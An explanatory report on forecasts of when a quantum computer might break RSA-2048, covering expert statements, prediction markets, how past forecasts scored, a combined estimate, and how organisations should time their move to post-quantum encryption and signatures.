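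In April 2023 Mattsson offered to bet $2,050 that no quantum computer would factor the RSA-2048 challenge number before 2050, and Bernstein accepted (*$2050 that no quantum computer will break RSA2048 before 2050*). Both men know the field well, but Mattsson thought the feat would more likely than not take until after 2050, while Bernstein expected it around 2032.

Scott Aaronson's best-known forecast, for 2028, is for a much easier task, since factoring 15 would count. The table lists it alongside other researchers' statements, with the event each one refers to, because the dates mean little on their own.

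| Date of statement | Who | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Mattsson | A quantum computer factors the RSA-2048 challenge number | Not before 2050 |
| January 2025 | Bernstein | First secret quantum attack | Median 2029 |
| January 2025 | Bernstein | First public demonstration of an attack | Median 2032 |
| November 2025 | Aaronson | Fault-tolerant run of Shor's algorithm, even on 15 | "A live possibility" before November 2028 |
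| December 2025 | Gidney | A logical operation that fails once in 10^12 attempts | Over 90% before 2030 |
| March 2026 (survey report) | Coish | Someone breaks RSA | Likely within 15–20 years |
| April 2026 | Hardware specialists, as reported by Aaronson | A machine able to break deployed cryptosystems | "Ought to be possible" by around 2029 |

A decade ago, Aaronson said that large quantum computers weren't imminent, and people often ask him why he has changed his mind. In December 2025 he replied with a friend's joke that this was like asking a 45-year-old why he used to say he was 35. He still didn't claim to know exactly how many years remained.

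In January 2025, Bernstein's median date for a public attack was still 2032, his original estimate. He saw no reason to change it after the Willow experiment, because he had expected such a result around then. The BSI team, however, cut four years from its estimate partly because of the same experiment.

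## What do prediction markets expect, and how have earlier forecasts fared?

In November 2026, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a quantum computer to factor its first RSA challenge number around March 2035, about five years sooner than they had expected in mid-2025. Forecasts like this change from day to day, so they can reflect news that a yearly survey misses. But few people take part, and the questions are often about an easier event than breaking RSA-2048. Almost none of the long-range forecasts are old enough to score.

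### The first RSA number

Metaculus combines the probabilities that volunteers submit and rewards accuracy with points instead of money. Its *When will a quantum computer running Shor's algorithm (or a similar one)* (2020) is the longest-running question on this subject. It is about when such a machine will first factor one of the "RSA numbers", increasingly large numbers that the company RSA Security published in 1991 as a factoring challenge.

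| Date of forecast | Forecasters | Median | Middle half of the probability | Wait until the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 98 | April 2039 | June 2032 to March 2054 | 14 years |
| July 2025 | 102 | January 2040 | May 2032 to November 2056 | 14.5 years |
| June 2026 | 134 | July 2034 | – | 8 years |
| November 2026 | 136 | March 2035 | – | 8 years |

Metaculus lists Gidney's million-qubit estimate as a key factor, but two months after he published it, the median forecast was slightly later than in January. The median moved much more in the following year, when the designs with fewer than 100,000 qubits appeared. Another 32 people joined the forecast that year, so newcomers may account for some of the change.

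The event in the Metaculus question may be much easier than breaking RSA-2048. Going by the question's title, a quantum computer would only need to factor the smallest RSA number, RSA-100, which has 100 decimal digits (330 bits) and which ordinary computers factored decades ago. Doubling the length of a number multiplies the operations in Shor's algorithm by about eight, so RSA-2048 takes roughly 240 times as many as RSA-100. Scaling Gidney's design down to RSA-100 gives about 27 million Toffoli gates and 225 logical qubits, close to what IBM plans for its Starling machine in 2029. This scaling is only a rule of thumb, but it suggests that the question could be settled years before anyone can read RSA-2048 traffic.

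The forecasts on related questions are inconsistent. In September 2025, a sidebar on Metaculus' *When will the first 49+ qubit universal quantum computer be constructed?* (2017) showed a median forecast of September 2035 for a quantum computer factoring RSA-2048. Two months earlier, the median for factoring any RSA number had been January 2040. RSA-2048 is itself an RSA number, so the date for factoring any RSA number can't be later than the date for RSA-2048. The forecasts probably conflict because different people answered the two questions, and only 19 had answered the one about RSA-2048.

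Small groups also produce unstable forecasts. In October 2024, Metaculus' *When will it cost less than $1000 to calculate the private key* (2020) had a median forecast of July 2040 for when breaking an RSA-2048 key would cost that little. By December the median was August 2045, although the number of forecasters had changed by only one, with 39 in one month and 40 in the other. In January 2025, Metaculus' *How many qubits will the best quantum processor have* (2024) had a median forecast of 14.7 million qubits for 2050, from four people. By September two more people had answered and the median was 2.69 million.

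### Play money and real money

In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay a fixed amount if an event happens. If a share that pays $1 costs 30 cents, traders as a group are treating the event as about 30% likely. On Manifold they use play money. In February 2026, 22 traders had bet on Manifold's *In what year will a quantum computer factor the RSA-2048 challenge number?*, with these results:

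| Period | Probability |
|---|---|
| 2025–2034 | 32% |
| 2035–2039 | 26% |
| 2040–2044 | 12% |
| 2045–2049 | 10% |
| 2050–2054 | 8% |
| 2055–2100 | 12% |

If the probability is spread evenly within each period, the median is mid-2038. But these figures assume that the machine arrives by 2100, because otherwise the market resolves as "not applicable". One trader complained that this skews the probabilities. The market's creator replied with the hope that people who expect it never to happen would stay away. If they do, the market loses the traders who would have lowered the price.

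Other Manifold markets show how much prices depend on the wording of the question and on who is trading. In November 2025, Manifold's *Will a quantum computer successfully use Shor’s algorithm*, which had 11 traders, gave a 15% chance of a quantum computer breaking a major public-key system by 2030. Two very similar markets listed beside it gave 18% and 33%. In a busy market, traders would profit from gaps like these until the prices converged.

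Real-money trading hasn't made these forecasts reliable. Kalshi, a US exchange, has a contract on the first "useful" quantum computer. Solflare's *When will the first useful quantum computer be developed?* listed its June 2026 prices as 7% before 2027, 37% before 2030, 57% before 2035 and 68% before 2040. The contract pays out if a quantum computer breaks RSA-2048 encryption or accurately simulates one of two biologically important molecules. If "accurately" is read generously, it could pay out long before any encryption is at risk. There was also almost no trading. CoinRithm's *When will the first useful quantum computer be developed?* showed no trades in 24 hours and only $173.70 of liquidity for the 2027 deadline, so a small bet could have moved the price.

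Polymarket, where people bet with cryptocurrency, had a clearer question about whether a quantum computer would derive the private key of an existing Bitcoin address. Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science*, from June 2026, reported that the market put the chance at 3% by the end of 2026 and 16% by the end of 2027. Aaronson told the magazine that these timeframes were probably too optimistic, although some specialists thought it possible within a few years. Richard Borghesi, who researches prediction markets at the University of South Florida, warned that prices may reflect short-term mood or a contract's wording.

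Distant deadlines give traders little reason to correct a wrong price. Suppose a trader is sure that Kalshi's event has a 75% chance of happening before 2040, and the price is 68 cents. The expected profit is 7 cents, or about 10%. If the payment comes at the end of 2039, that is a return of 0.7% a year, far less than a savings account might pay. Mattsson's bet on RSA-2048 raised the same problem. Daniel Apon accepted it but asked whether the stake would rise with inflation, because otherwise he expected his winnings to be worth very little by the time he received them.

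These markets also depend on public evidence, so their prices are forecasts of a public announcement, and the first working machine could come earlier. Manifold's market on the year requires a peer-reviewed paper, and Kalshi relies on journals, news organisations and companies' publications. If an intelligence agency broke RSA-2048 in secret, it would not count in either market. Kalshi also bans anyone with material non-public information from trading, which excludes people who know about unpublished progress.

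### When ordinary computers could settle the question

Some questions count any way of breaking RSA, whether by Shor's algorithm on a quantum computer or by a new method for ordinary computers. In May 2026, one such question, Manifold's *Will the prime factors of RSA-2048 be known before 2030?*, stood at 12% with 36 traders.

Ordinary computers did set several factoring records in 2026. In September, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored RSA-260, an 862-bit number, and ended a record that had stood since 2020. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* first reported that he had apparently not used AI. But the tracking site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) credits AI-assisted work to adapt factoring software to graphics processors. Sixteen days later, as Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, recounts, an Anthropic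 researcher went further. In *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026), Stephen Weis published the two factors of an 896-bit number and credited the company's AI, Claude. Lu followed in November with RSA-270, which is one bit shorter. (Some RSA numbers are named after their length in decimal digits and others after their length in bits.)

*Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the RSA-896 run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, where a GPU-year is one graphics processor running for a year. *Is RSA broken?* estimates that a 1024-bit key would take about 30 times as much work, which a large computing company could manage. RSA-2048 would take about 35 billion times as much work as RSA-896, or roughly a trillion GPU-years. Even at a dollar per GPU-hour, that would cost about $9 quadrillion.

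Cook's *New RSA number factored* gets a similar result from a standard formula. It rates RSA-260 at 74 bits of security and RSA-2048 at 107. Each extra bit doubles the work, so RSA-2048 is about 9 billion times harder to factor. Faster software and more processors can't close a gap that large, but better mathematics might. In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found two ways to make attacks on 1024-bit keys cheaper. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure.

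A question's cost condition can also be harder to meet than it looks. Metaculus' *Will it cost less than $1000 to calculate the private key* is about an RSA-2048 key in 2030. By December 2024, 112 people had answered it, and together they gave it a 25% chance. Suppose Google built its million-qubit machine for $1 billion and used it only for Gidney's five-day attack. In five years it could break about 365 keys, at $2.7 million each for the hardware alone. Without a mathematical breakthrough, the price would have to fall by a factor of nearly 3,000, so 25% looks far too high.

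### Share prices are a weak signal

Investors in quantum companies have much more money at stake than the traders on these sites. Shares in those companies fell by 40% or more in January 2025 after Jensen Huang estimated that practical quantum computers were 15 to 20 years away. In principle, the size of the fall could indicate how much later investors came to expect them. If investors discount future profits by 11% a year, a five-year delay cuts the present value of those profits by 41%.

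But Huang had not published any new measurements, and the companies were fragile for other reasons. According to Brookings' *What to do while pursuing the promise of quantum computing*, Rigetti had revenue of $10 million in 2024, over half of it from the US government, and D-Wave had $8.8 million. Both were warned that year that they might lose their stock-exchange listings. Companies with so little revenue depend on raising money from investors, so a change in investors' mood can hurt them even if the technology is progressing as before. In March, at an Nvidia event with 13 quantum companies, Huang appeared to soften his remarks.

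Share prices also reflect expected profits, but a government's code-breaking machine wouldn't need to be profitable. Google and IBM do some of the most advanced work on quantum computers, but their share prices depend mainly on their other businesses.

### What has come due

Forecasters often grade probability forecasts with the Brier score. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

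In 2015 Michele Mosca put the chance of a quantum computer breaking RSA-2048 at one in seven by 2026 and one in two by 2031. With a few weeks of 2026 left, nobody has publicly done it, so his first forecast has a squared error of about 0.02, compared with 0.0001 for someone who had said 1%. This is very weak evidence that the sceptic's forecast was better, because no machine by 2026 was 86% likely on Mosca's odds and 99% likely on the sceptic's.

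Mosca's second forecast will be a better test. His original odds gave a 6 in 7 chance that no such machine would exist by the end of 2026, and a 5 in 14 chance that one would arrive between then and 2031. If none arrives by the end of 2026, those odds imply a 42% chance of one in the following five years. The experts in his latest survey put the chance within ten years at 28–49%, so they are considerably more cautious than he was in 2015.

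The US National Academies concluded in 2019 that a CRQC within the next decade would be highly unexpected, according to Mattsson. That judgement looks sound so far, though the decade runs until around 2029. It can't be given a Brier score because "highly unexpected" isn't a number. The five-year forecasts in the first Global Risk Institute survey, also from 2019, ran to 2024, when no CRQC was publicly known. The survey's ten-year forecasts run to 2029.

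In April 2023, Mattsson forecast that the quantum computing industry would shrink drastically, because investors had become wary of losses and the machines had no profitable uses. He also expected hardware to improve more slowly. His forecast has done badly. Error correction has since advanced on Willow and Helios, and the US government has put more money into the field. He was largely right about the lack of profitable uses, but wrong to think that progress depended on them.

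The largest number factored with Shor's algorithm went from 15 to 21 in about ten years, a gain of half a bit. Cook (2025), in *Extrapolating quantum factoring*, pointed out that at this rate someone should have factored 35 by now, but *Is RSA broken?* still listed 21 as the record on 1 December 2026. Extrapolating the same trend to a 1024-bit key gives about 20,000 years, which is too pessimistic to be useful.

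Traders on Manifold were too optimistic about the same milestone. In September 2025, the market *Will a quantum computer factor a 6-bit number before 2026?* gave an 88% chance of factoring a number above 31. Nobody had done so by the end of the year, but in January the creator clarified that the deadline was the end of 2026. By May the renamed market had fallen to 51%. If the original title is taken literally, the September price gets a Brier score of 0.77, which is very poor. Some traders may have been betting on the later deadline, though, and one had already asked what the ban on "pre-compilation" meant.

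| Forecast | Made | Probability | Result by 5 December 2026 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosca: RSA-2048 broken by 2026 | 2015 | 1 in 7 | Not publicly | 0.02, if nothing changes this month |
| Sevilla and Riedel: proof-of-concept fault tolerance before 2026 | 2020 | Under 5% | Arguably not | Under 0.0025 |
| Manifold: number above 31 factored before 2026 | September 2025 | 88% | No | 0.77, under the original title |
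| Polymarket: Bitcoin key derived by end of 2026 | June 2026 | 3% | Not publicly | 0.0009, if nothing changes this month |
| National Academies: CRQC within a decade | 2019 | "Highly unexpected" | Due around 2029 | None possible |
| Mosca: RSA-2048 broken by 2031 | 2015 | 1 in 2 | Due in 2031 | – |

Every scored event in the table either didn't happen or arguably didn't. Someone who had given them all a 0% chance would have a perfect record until the first machine arrived.

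Hardware milestones happen more often, but forecasts of them are weak evidence of skill at predicting when error correction will start to work. For example, the Metaculus question about a computer with at least 49 qubits opened in March 2017 and resolved in May 2018, so a good forecast would mainly have shown skill at predicting chip announcements a year ahead. The record therefore gives no good reason to trust surveys over markets, or either over trend models, for dates in the 2030s.

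### Combining forecasts without counting evidence twice

None of these methods has earned more trust than the others, so it makes sense to combine them. But it would be a mistake to treat forecasts based on the same news as independent. For example, Metaculus forecasters and the surveyed experts both cite Gidney's 2025 estimate, and the creator of Manifold's market on the year based its periods on expert opinion.

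Suppose someone starts with a 10% estimate and then sees three forecasts of 37%. Moving from 10% to 37% multiplies the odds by about 5.3, from 0.11 to 0.59. If each forecast came from separate evidence, the three together would justify multiplying the odds by 5.3 three times, to about 16 to 1, or 94%. If all three came from the same evidence, the estimate should rise only to 37%.

A simple formula shows how much the overlap matters. If *n* equally accurate forecasts have errors with a correlation of *r*, their average is as reliable as that of this many independent forecasts:

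effective number = *n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*]

With a correlation of 0.8, three forecasts provide as much information as 1.15 independent ones, and ten provide only as much as 1.22. The true correlation is unknown, but it is probably high for forecasts that rely on the same few papers. A practical approach is to group similar forecasts, average within each group, and then average the group results.

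We first convert every forecast into one about whether a machine will be able to break RSA-2048 by the end of 2035.

| Source | Original forecast | Adjustment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert survey | 28–49% within ten years | Take the midpoint | 38% |
| Manifold | 32% by the end of 2034 | Add one year; allow a 5% chance of no machine by 2100 | 35% |
| Metaculus | 50% by March 2035 for any RSA number | Assume RSA-2048 takes three more years | 37% |
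| Trend of past machines | 5% by about 2035 | Double it, as Sevilla did, in case the model is wrong | 10% |
| Company roadmaps | Over 50% by the early 2030s | Extend to 2035 | 60% |

The Metaculus adjustment is the least certain because it requires estimating the chance that any RSA number will be factored by the end of 2032, which depends on the forecast's spread as well as its median. In July 2025, the date by which the forecast gave a 25% chance was a little under half as far away as the median date. If that ratio still holds, the 25% date is now late 2030, and the chance by the end of 2032 is about 37%.

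The survey, Manifold and Metaculus all collect opinions about the same evidence, so they form one group, which averages 37%. The two models form another. Company roadmaps are plans, and several of the people who extrapolate from them sell protection against quantum attack, so roadmaps deserve less weight than past machines. If roadmaps get a quarter of the weight, the models average about 22%. Weighting the two groups equally gives a combined estimate of 30%.

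This result depends much more on the roadmaps than on the exact opinion figures. Ignoring the roadmaps lowers it to about 24%, and giving them the same weight as past machines raises it to 36%. Even 24% is higher than the one in six that Gershteyn and Alber give for an easier target, because their engineering estimate adds almost nothing by 2035.

The same grouping helps when updating the combined estimate. The latest expert survey closed before the smaller designs of 2026 appeared, but the Metaculus median moved more than five years earlier around the time they came out. If experts give a higher probability in the next survey because of those designs, the combined estimate should rise by less than the survey result does, since Metaculus forecasters have probably already accounted for the designs.

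## If the date is uncertain, when must the change of encryption begin?

To decide when to start replacing its encryption, a hospital or a bank needs to consider how long its data must stay secret and how long the replacement will take, as well as the 30% chance of a code-breaking machine by the end of 2035. On current forecasts, an organisation whose data must stay secret for ten years or more should already have started. One whose data must stay secret for only a few months has more time to protect it, though it may still have to hurry to replace its digital signatures.

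### The last message before the switch

In *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, Mosca (2015) argued that systems have to change before a large quantum computer exists, and that systems protecting long-term secrets have to change even earlier. He gave an inequality for calculating how much earlier.

Suppose an organisation starts today and finishes in *y* years. Until then, some of its messages still rely on RSA or elliptic curves. The last of these goes out in year *y* and must stay secret for its whole shelf life of *x* years, until year *x* + *y*. If the first CRQC appears in year *z*, an attacker who recorded that message can read it too early whenever

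*x* + *y* > *z*

The latest safe starting date is therefore *z* − *x* − *y* years from now. If this number is negative, the organisation is already late.

Suppose messages must stay secret for ten years, the migration takes five years, and a quantum computer that can break the old encryption arrives in year 12. The last vulnerable message, sent in year 5, must stay secret until year 15, but an attacker can read it three years earlier. Every vulnerable message sent after year 2 can also be read too soon, so three years of traffic are exposed. Finishing the migration a year earlier would protect one of those years. If the machine arrived in year 3 instead, an attacker could read everything sent during the migration, plus the previous seven years' messages, which even an instant migration could not have protected.

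The inequality matters only for traffic that somebody records and later considers worth using a quantum computer to decrypt. But it applies to any way of breaking encryption, quantum or not. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses don't affect the US post-quantum standards. Still, some of today's encryption could fail before any quantum computer can break it.

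### From one date to a range of odds

Nobody knows *z*, so a planner has to use a probability instead. If *F*(*t*) is the chance that a CRQC exists within *t* years, then *F*(*x* + *y*) is the chance that the last vulnerable message is exposed. The latest Global Risk Institute survey puts *F* at 28–49% for ten years and 51–70% for fifteen. With ten years of shelf life and five of migration, the old encryption has to hold for fifteen years, so the chance of exposure is 51–70%. With three years of shelf life and seven of migration, it is 28–49%.

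These odds are for the last message. In the first case, a message sent at the start has to stay secret for only ten years, so its chance of exposure is 28–49%. Because the experts answered about a year ago, the odds are 4 or 5 percentage points too low for an organisation that starts now.

To get odds for other periods, Animesh Shaw (2026), in *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration*, fitted a standard curve to the survey's lower figures and another to its upper ones:

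*F*(*t*) = 1 − exp[−(*t* ÷ *α*)^*β*]

The curve for the lower figures has *α* = 17.9 years and *β* = 1.91, and the curve for the upper figures has *α* = 13.2 years and *β* = 1.43. The table uses both curves.

| Shelf life | Migration time | Old encryption must hold for | Chance that a CRQC comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 years | 5 years | 8–22% (curve) |
| 3 years | 7 years | 10 years | 28–49% (survey) |
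| 10 years | 5 years | 15 years | 51–70% (survey) |
| 10 years | 10 years | 20 years | 71–84% (curve) |
| 30 years | 5 years | 35 years | 97–98% (curve) |

The bottom row overstates the certainty, because a curve of this type has to climb towards 100%, while a few of the surveyed experts were far from certain that a practical quantum computer would arrive even within thirty years. A more sceptical planner could use the forecast by Gershteyn and Alber, which gives about a 30% chance by 2040. The case with ten years of shelf life and five of migration then has a risk of a little over 30%. That is about half the survey's figure, but few hospitals would knowingly accept it for their patients' records.

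Shaw also estimates the cost of each year of delay by multiplying the value of the new data sent that year by the share that an attacker can record and by the chance that a CRQC arrives while the data is still sensitive. If a company sends $1 million worth of data in a year, the data has a ten-year shelf life, and an attacker can record half of it, a year's delay costs between $140,000 and $245,000. Shaw then subtracts an amount for data that ordinary hackers would steal first.

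He applied the method to four public software systems, using inputs he assumed from their documentation. In a national identity platform, registration files that must stay secret for fifty years had a quantum cost of about $800,000 for each year of delay, compared with $10,000 for ordinary theft. In a banking platform whose records last 5 to 15 years, adding the quantum risk didn't change the order of priorities. The dollar amounts are only illustrations, so his analysis of what drives them is more useful. For the most important data in each system, the value of the data and how fast new data arrives explained 73–91% of the uncertainty in the quantum cost, while the arrival date of the CRQC explained 3–17%. A security team may therefore learn more from listing the data it holds than from waiting for a better forecast.

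*GAUGE* (2026) models the change of encryption as a problem of when to stop waiting for better information. Waiting is often sensible when a decision is expensive and hard to reverse, but it has an unusual drawback here because data keeps leaking in the meantime. In the model, the best policy is to act once the probability of a CRQC passes a threshold, and Mosca's inequality is the special case in which the date is certain. The model also implies that a single deadline leaves organisations with very different risks. For an organisation that finishes at the end of 2035, the last messages sent under the old encryption must stay secret until 2040 if their shelf life is five years, and until 2065 if it is thirty.

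### Why signatures follow a different rule

Recording signatures today doesn't help a forger, who needs a working quantum computer while people still accept the old algorithm. If everyone who checks signatures could stop accepting RSA overnight, they could safely wait until the night before the first CRQC arrived.

The people and devices that check signatures take years to change. A car or router accepts a software update only if the signature matches a public key that the factory built in, and sometimes the owner can't replace that key without replacing the hardware. An attacker who works out the corresponding private key can sign malware, and the device will install it. The digital-rights group EFF warned in April 2026 that systems that switch late would be open to this attack and to impersonation.

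*Quantum-Ready Secure WAN* (2026), a framework for the networks that link an organisation's sites, keeps the form of Mosca's inequality but redefines the terms. It replaces shelf life with how long others must be able to trust a device, an identity or a signed item, and it includes replacing certificates and hardware in the migration time. If a manufacturer needs four years to change its designs, and the last old device stays in service for fifteen, the old signatures have to hold for nineteen years. On Shaw's curves, the chance that a CRQC arrives within that time is 67–82%. Unlike the sender of a recorded message, the manufacturer can still limit the damage by recalling or disconnecting the devices in time.

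The most valuable targets are root keys, which are used to certify many other keys. A browser trusts a bank's website because a chain of signatures leads back to a root key on the browser's list. *On Quantum Timelines*, by a cryptographer at PQShield, which sells post-quantum products, predicts that the owners of a slow and expensive first machine will attack keys like these, and will decrypt recorded traffic in bulk only when the machines become cheap and fast. The slow designs of 2026 are therefore more dangerous than they look, because a single root key could be worth the nine months that one of the atomic machines would need to break it. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography library of Go, a programming language that much of the internet's server software uses, considers even one broken key a month potentially catastrophic (*A Cryptography Engineer's Perspective on Quantum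 Computing Timelines*, 2026).

Until early 2026 Valsorda thought engineers should change encryption at once but take their time over signatures, because post-quantum signatures are much larger. An elliptic-curve signature takes 64 bytes, and one in ML-DSA, the main post-quantum standard, takes about 2,400. Many protocols were designed for small signatures. By April he had dropped the advice to take time over signatures, because he now thought too little time was left to redesign the protocols properly.

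Google changed its priorities at about the same time. In *Quantum frontiers may be closer than they appear*, published in March 2026, it put authentication first and advised other engineering teams to do the same. The internet company Cloudflare infers that Google is worried about a CRQC as soon as 2030. That inference is reasonable, since recorded secrets would be the main concern if a CRQC were decades away. But Google's Chrome browser already supported post-quantum encryption, so much of the work Google had left was also on signatures.

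### How long earlier changes took

The closest precedent is the replacement of SHA-1, a hash function, which reduces a file of any length to a short fingerprint. A digital signature covers the fingerprint instead of the whole file, so if two files have the same fingerprint, a signature on one is also valid for the other.

In February 2005 the cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang and her colleagues announced a way to find pairs of files with the same SHA-1 hash much faster than by trial and error. The replacement, SHA-256, had been a US standard since 2002. Yet certificate authorities, which confirm websites' identities, issued SHA-1 certificates until the end of 2015, and Chrome accepted them until January 2017. A month later, twelve years after Wang's announcement, researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced the first actual pair. Outside the web the change is still going on, and the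 US standards institute has set a deadline of the end of 2030 for retiring SHA-1 completely.

| Change | Replacement ready | Old version out of use | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-1 to SHA-256 in web certificates | 2002 | January 2017 (Chrome) | over 14 years |
| TLS 1.0 to TLS 1.2, the protocol behind secure websites | August 2008 | 2020 (main browsers) | about 12 years |
| Triple DES to AES in US government encryption | November 2001 | end of 2023 | 22 years |

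The current change is harder in some ways than the move from SHA-1 to SHA-256. Valsorda points out that SHA-256 was a better drop-in replacement than the new algorithms are, and that SHA-1 did far fewer jobs than RSA and elliptic curves do. Yet he writes that the switch "took forever". But past migrations were slow partly because few people felt any need to hurry. In 2005, the attack on SHA-1 was still too expensive for anyone to carry out. Organisations that felt more threatened might move faster than those migrations suggest.

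The change to post-quantum encryption on the web has been much quicker. Chrome turned it on by default in 2024, and Grover and colleagues cite Cloudflare figures showing that by 2026 it protected more than half of the web traffic that people generate. A few companies run the most popular browsers and a large share of the servers, so their decisions accounted for most of the change. Grover and colleagues regard web connections as the easiest case, because the two ends negotiate an algorithm each time they connect and the keys last only for a session. By contrast, the keys that sign firmware, the built-in software of a device, can stay in use for more than a decade.

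A migration that has reached half of the traffic is also unfinished, because Mosca's inequality counts the time until the last vulnerable message. As long as both ends of a connection still support the old algorithm, an attacker may be able to tamper with their opening messages and make them fall back on it, so the migration is complete only when somebody switches the old algorithm off.

In systems with no owner, people must also agree to the change. Taproot, Bitcoin's last major upgrade, took 3 years and 10 months from proposal to activation, according to Neha Narula, a digital-currency researcher at MIT, in *bitcoin and quantum computing* (2026). Some wallets and exchanges took months or years more to support it. Taproot was optional and uncontroversial compared with replacing every owner's signatures. Gershteyn and Alber nonetheless think that if Bitcoin and Ethereum had started promptly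 in 2026, they could have finished between 2029 and 2031.

Organizations can also partly choose how long migration takes. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward the planned end of their own migrations, from several years away to the first half of 2027. Both are young companies with modern systems and plenty of engineers, so a bank with forty-year-old software can't expect to match them. But the bank can choose what to migrate first. If it moves its most sensitive archive in the first year, the migration time for that archive is one year, even if the full migration takes ten.

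### What nobody can repair afterwards

Nobody can re-encrypt a copy of data that an attacker already holds. Most other security failures allow some recovery. For example, a company can patch a flaw, cancel a stolen card or change a password.

Some hardware may not change in time. Many processors offer a sealed area where a program can run out of reach of the computer's owner, and the chip signs a statement that nobody has tampered with the program. Cloud companies use this to reassure customers with confidential data. Valsorda had heard of no progress on post-quantum keys for these chips, and because new hardware takes years to design and install, he has stopped relying on them and had to reassess an entire project.

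If a key is the only proof of identity and a CRQC arrives before users have moved to new keys, the operator must either keep accepting the old ones, which lets thieves impersonate their owners, or reject them, which locks the owners out. This problem is certain to arise for some cryptocurrency accounts. Babbush and colleagues estimate that up to 2.3 million exposed bitcoins are dormant, many because their owners have lost the keys. Those owners can't move their coins however much notice they get.

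Late starters also have to work fast, and rushed cryptographic changes tend to break things. INFORMS (2026), the professional society for operations research, published an article on how fragile these systems already are. Expired certificates crash critical services, and updates to a cryptographic library can break working software. A team with five months, unlike one with five years, can't try the new algorithm on a few machines first. It has to change everything at once, perhaps while competing with every other late starter for the same specialists.

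Many banks seem likely to start late. *Quantum Threat Timeline 2025* (Global Risk Institute, 2025) reports interviews with executives, mainly from financial institutions. All of them knew about the threat, and all agreed that a clear directive from regulators would make financial institutions act immediately. They guessed that regulators would act in one to five years. For data with a three-year shelf life and a seven-year migration, waiting five years for a directive adds to the migration time and raises the chance of exposure from 28–49% to 51–70%.

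### How much warning to expect

Waiting is riskier because a CRQC may arrive without years of warning. Factoring records may come too late to be a useful warning, and Babbush and colleagues argue the same about demonstrations of breaking elliptic-curve keys. A team that has solved its scaling problems could go quickly from breaking a 32-bit key to breaking a 256-bit one, which takes about eight times as many logical qubits and, by the usual rule of thumb, about 500 times as many operations. Babbush and colleagues therefore regard a public demonstration on a 32-bit key as "a potential signal that PQC adoption has already failed".

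Because they also expect programmes to grow more secretive near the goal, they suggest that the first sign of a CRQC might be a theft on a blockchain. However, this sign would reveal only a CRQC used for theft. An intelligence agency that could read a rival's messages would be foolish to reveal that ability by taking coins.

When a quantum company stops publishing, it can be a sign that the company is close to success. Valsorda repeats Scott Aaronson's comparison with nuclear fission, which largely disappeared from open research between 1939 and 1940. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on the subject, and he warned Stalin that the Americans were probably building a bomb. But a quantum company might also stop publishing to protect a patent or because its machine doesn't work.

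A public company is unlikely to build a code-breaking quantum computer without any notice. Quantum companies raise money by announcing results, and a machine with hundreds of thousands of qubits would need specialised suppliers and a large staff, which are hard to hide. A government programme with its own suppliers could keep one secret. In one sense the warning has already come, since PostQuantum reports that Aaronson told readers in April that his post about 2029 was their warning.

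The weaknesses found by Anthropic and OpenAI are a recent example of how such news might reach the public. Their researchers made the discoveries over several months and told the US government first. The public heard in December, with advice to hurry but no details of the methods. A responsible company that built the first CRQC might well do the same. Defenders would then have a few months, which is enough to speed up a migration in progress but not to start and finish a new one.

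### Does the chance of a machine by 2030 oblige everyone to act?

Valsorda's post of April 2026 is the best-known case for acting immediately. He thinks people should ask themselves, "are you 100% sure a CRQC will NOT exist in 2030?" Many instead look for proof that one will exist by then, find none and carry on as before. Since several respected specialists consider such a machine possible by 2030, he doesn't see how a non-specialist could justify a probability below 1%. People who rely on encryption expect far better than a 99% chance of being safe.

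His claim about the odds is sound. Cloudflare cites the chief technology officer of IBM's Quantum Safe business, who can't rule out attacks on high-value targets as early as 2029. Narula reports that a co-author of a recent Google paper wouldn't bet against a 10% chance by 2030. Even critics of the alarm don't clearly put the chance below 1%. *Quantum computing and blockchains*, from the cryptocurrency investor a16z crypto, calls a CRQC in the 2020s "highly unlikely" and says nobody is close to building one, but both statements are compatible with a 3% chance.

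Whether a 1% risk justifies starting now depends on how much an organization could lose. Suppose that starting now instead of in three years costs an extra $1 million and would prevent the loss a CRQC would otherwise cause. If the chance of a CRQC is 1%, starting now is worth the money only if that loss would exceed $100 million. If the chance is 10%, the loss has to exceed $10 million. A certificate authority, a maker of operating systems or a national health service would lose well over $100 million, while a small furniture shop would lose less than $10 million.

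The calculation also depends on how much an early start changes the outcome. Narula multiplies the chance that a CRQC exists by a given date by the chance that Bitcoin has failed to upgrade by then. If the first is 10% and the second is 50%, the risk is 5%. Starting work reduces only the second number. The reduction is large for Bitcoin, which needs years to agree on any upgrade, and very small for a company that could change its few systems in a month.

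Valsorda himself makes this kind of trade-off when he considers the new algorithms. Some engineers want to combine an old signature with a new one, so that a forger would have to break both. He rejects this for most uses because it would take time to design and would protect users only if someone broke ML-DSA on an ordinary computer before a CRQC arrived. He may be right, but nobody can rule that out either. If that were always enough reason to act, it would justify the double signatures as well. He accepts the risk to ML-DSA but not the risk from a CRQC because he has compared what each precaution requires with what it prevents, and other organisations are entitled to make the same comparison.

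In a footnote he explains that he is addressing his colleagues and the people who decide when post-quantum cryptography is deployed, not everyone. They need to act at once because millions of users depend on their choices and can't make the change themselves. Anyone with long-lived secrets would also have to start now, even if a CRQC before 2035 were impossible. PQShield suggests more generally that each organisation choose its own "Q-Day", the date on which the risk becomes greater than the organisation is willing to accept.

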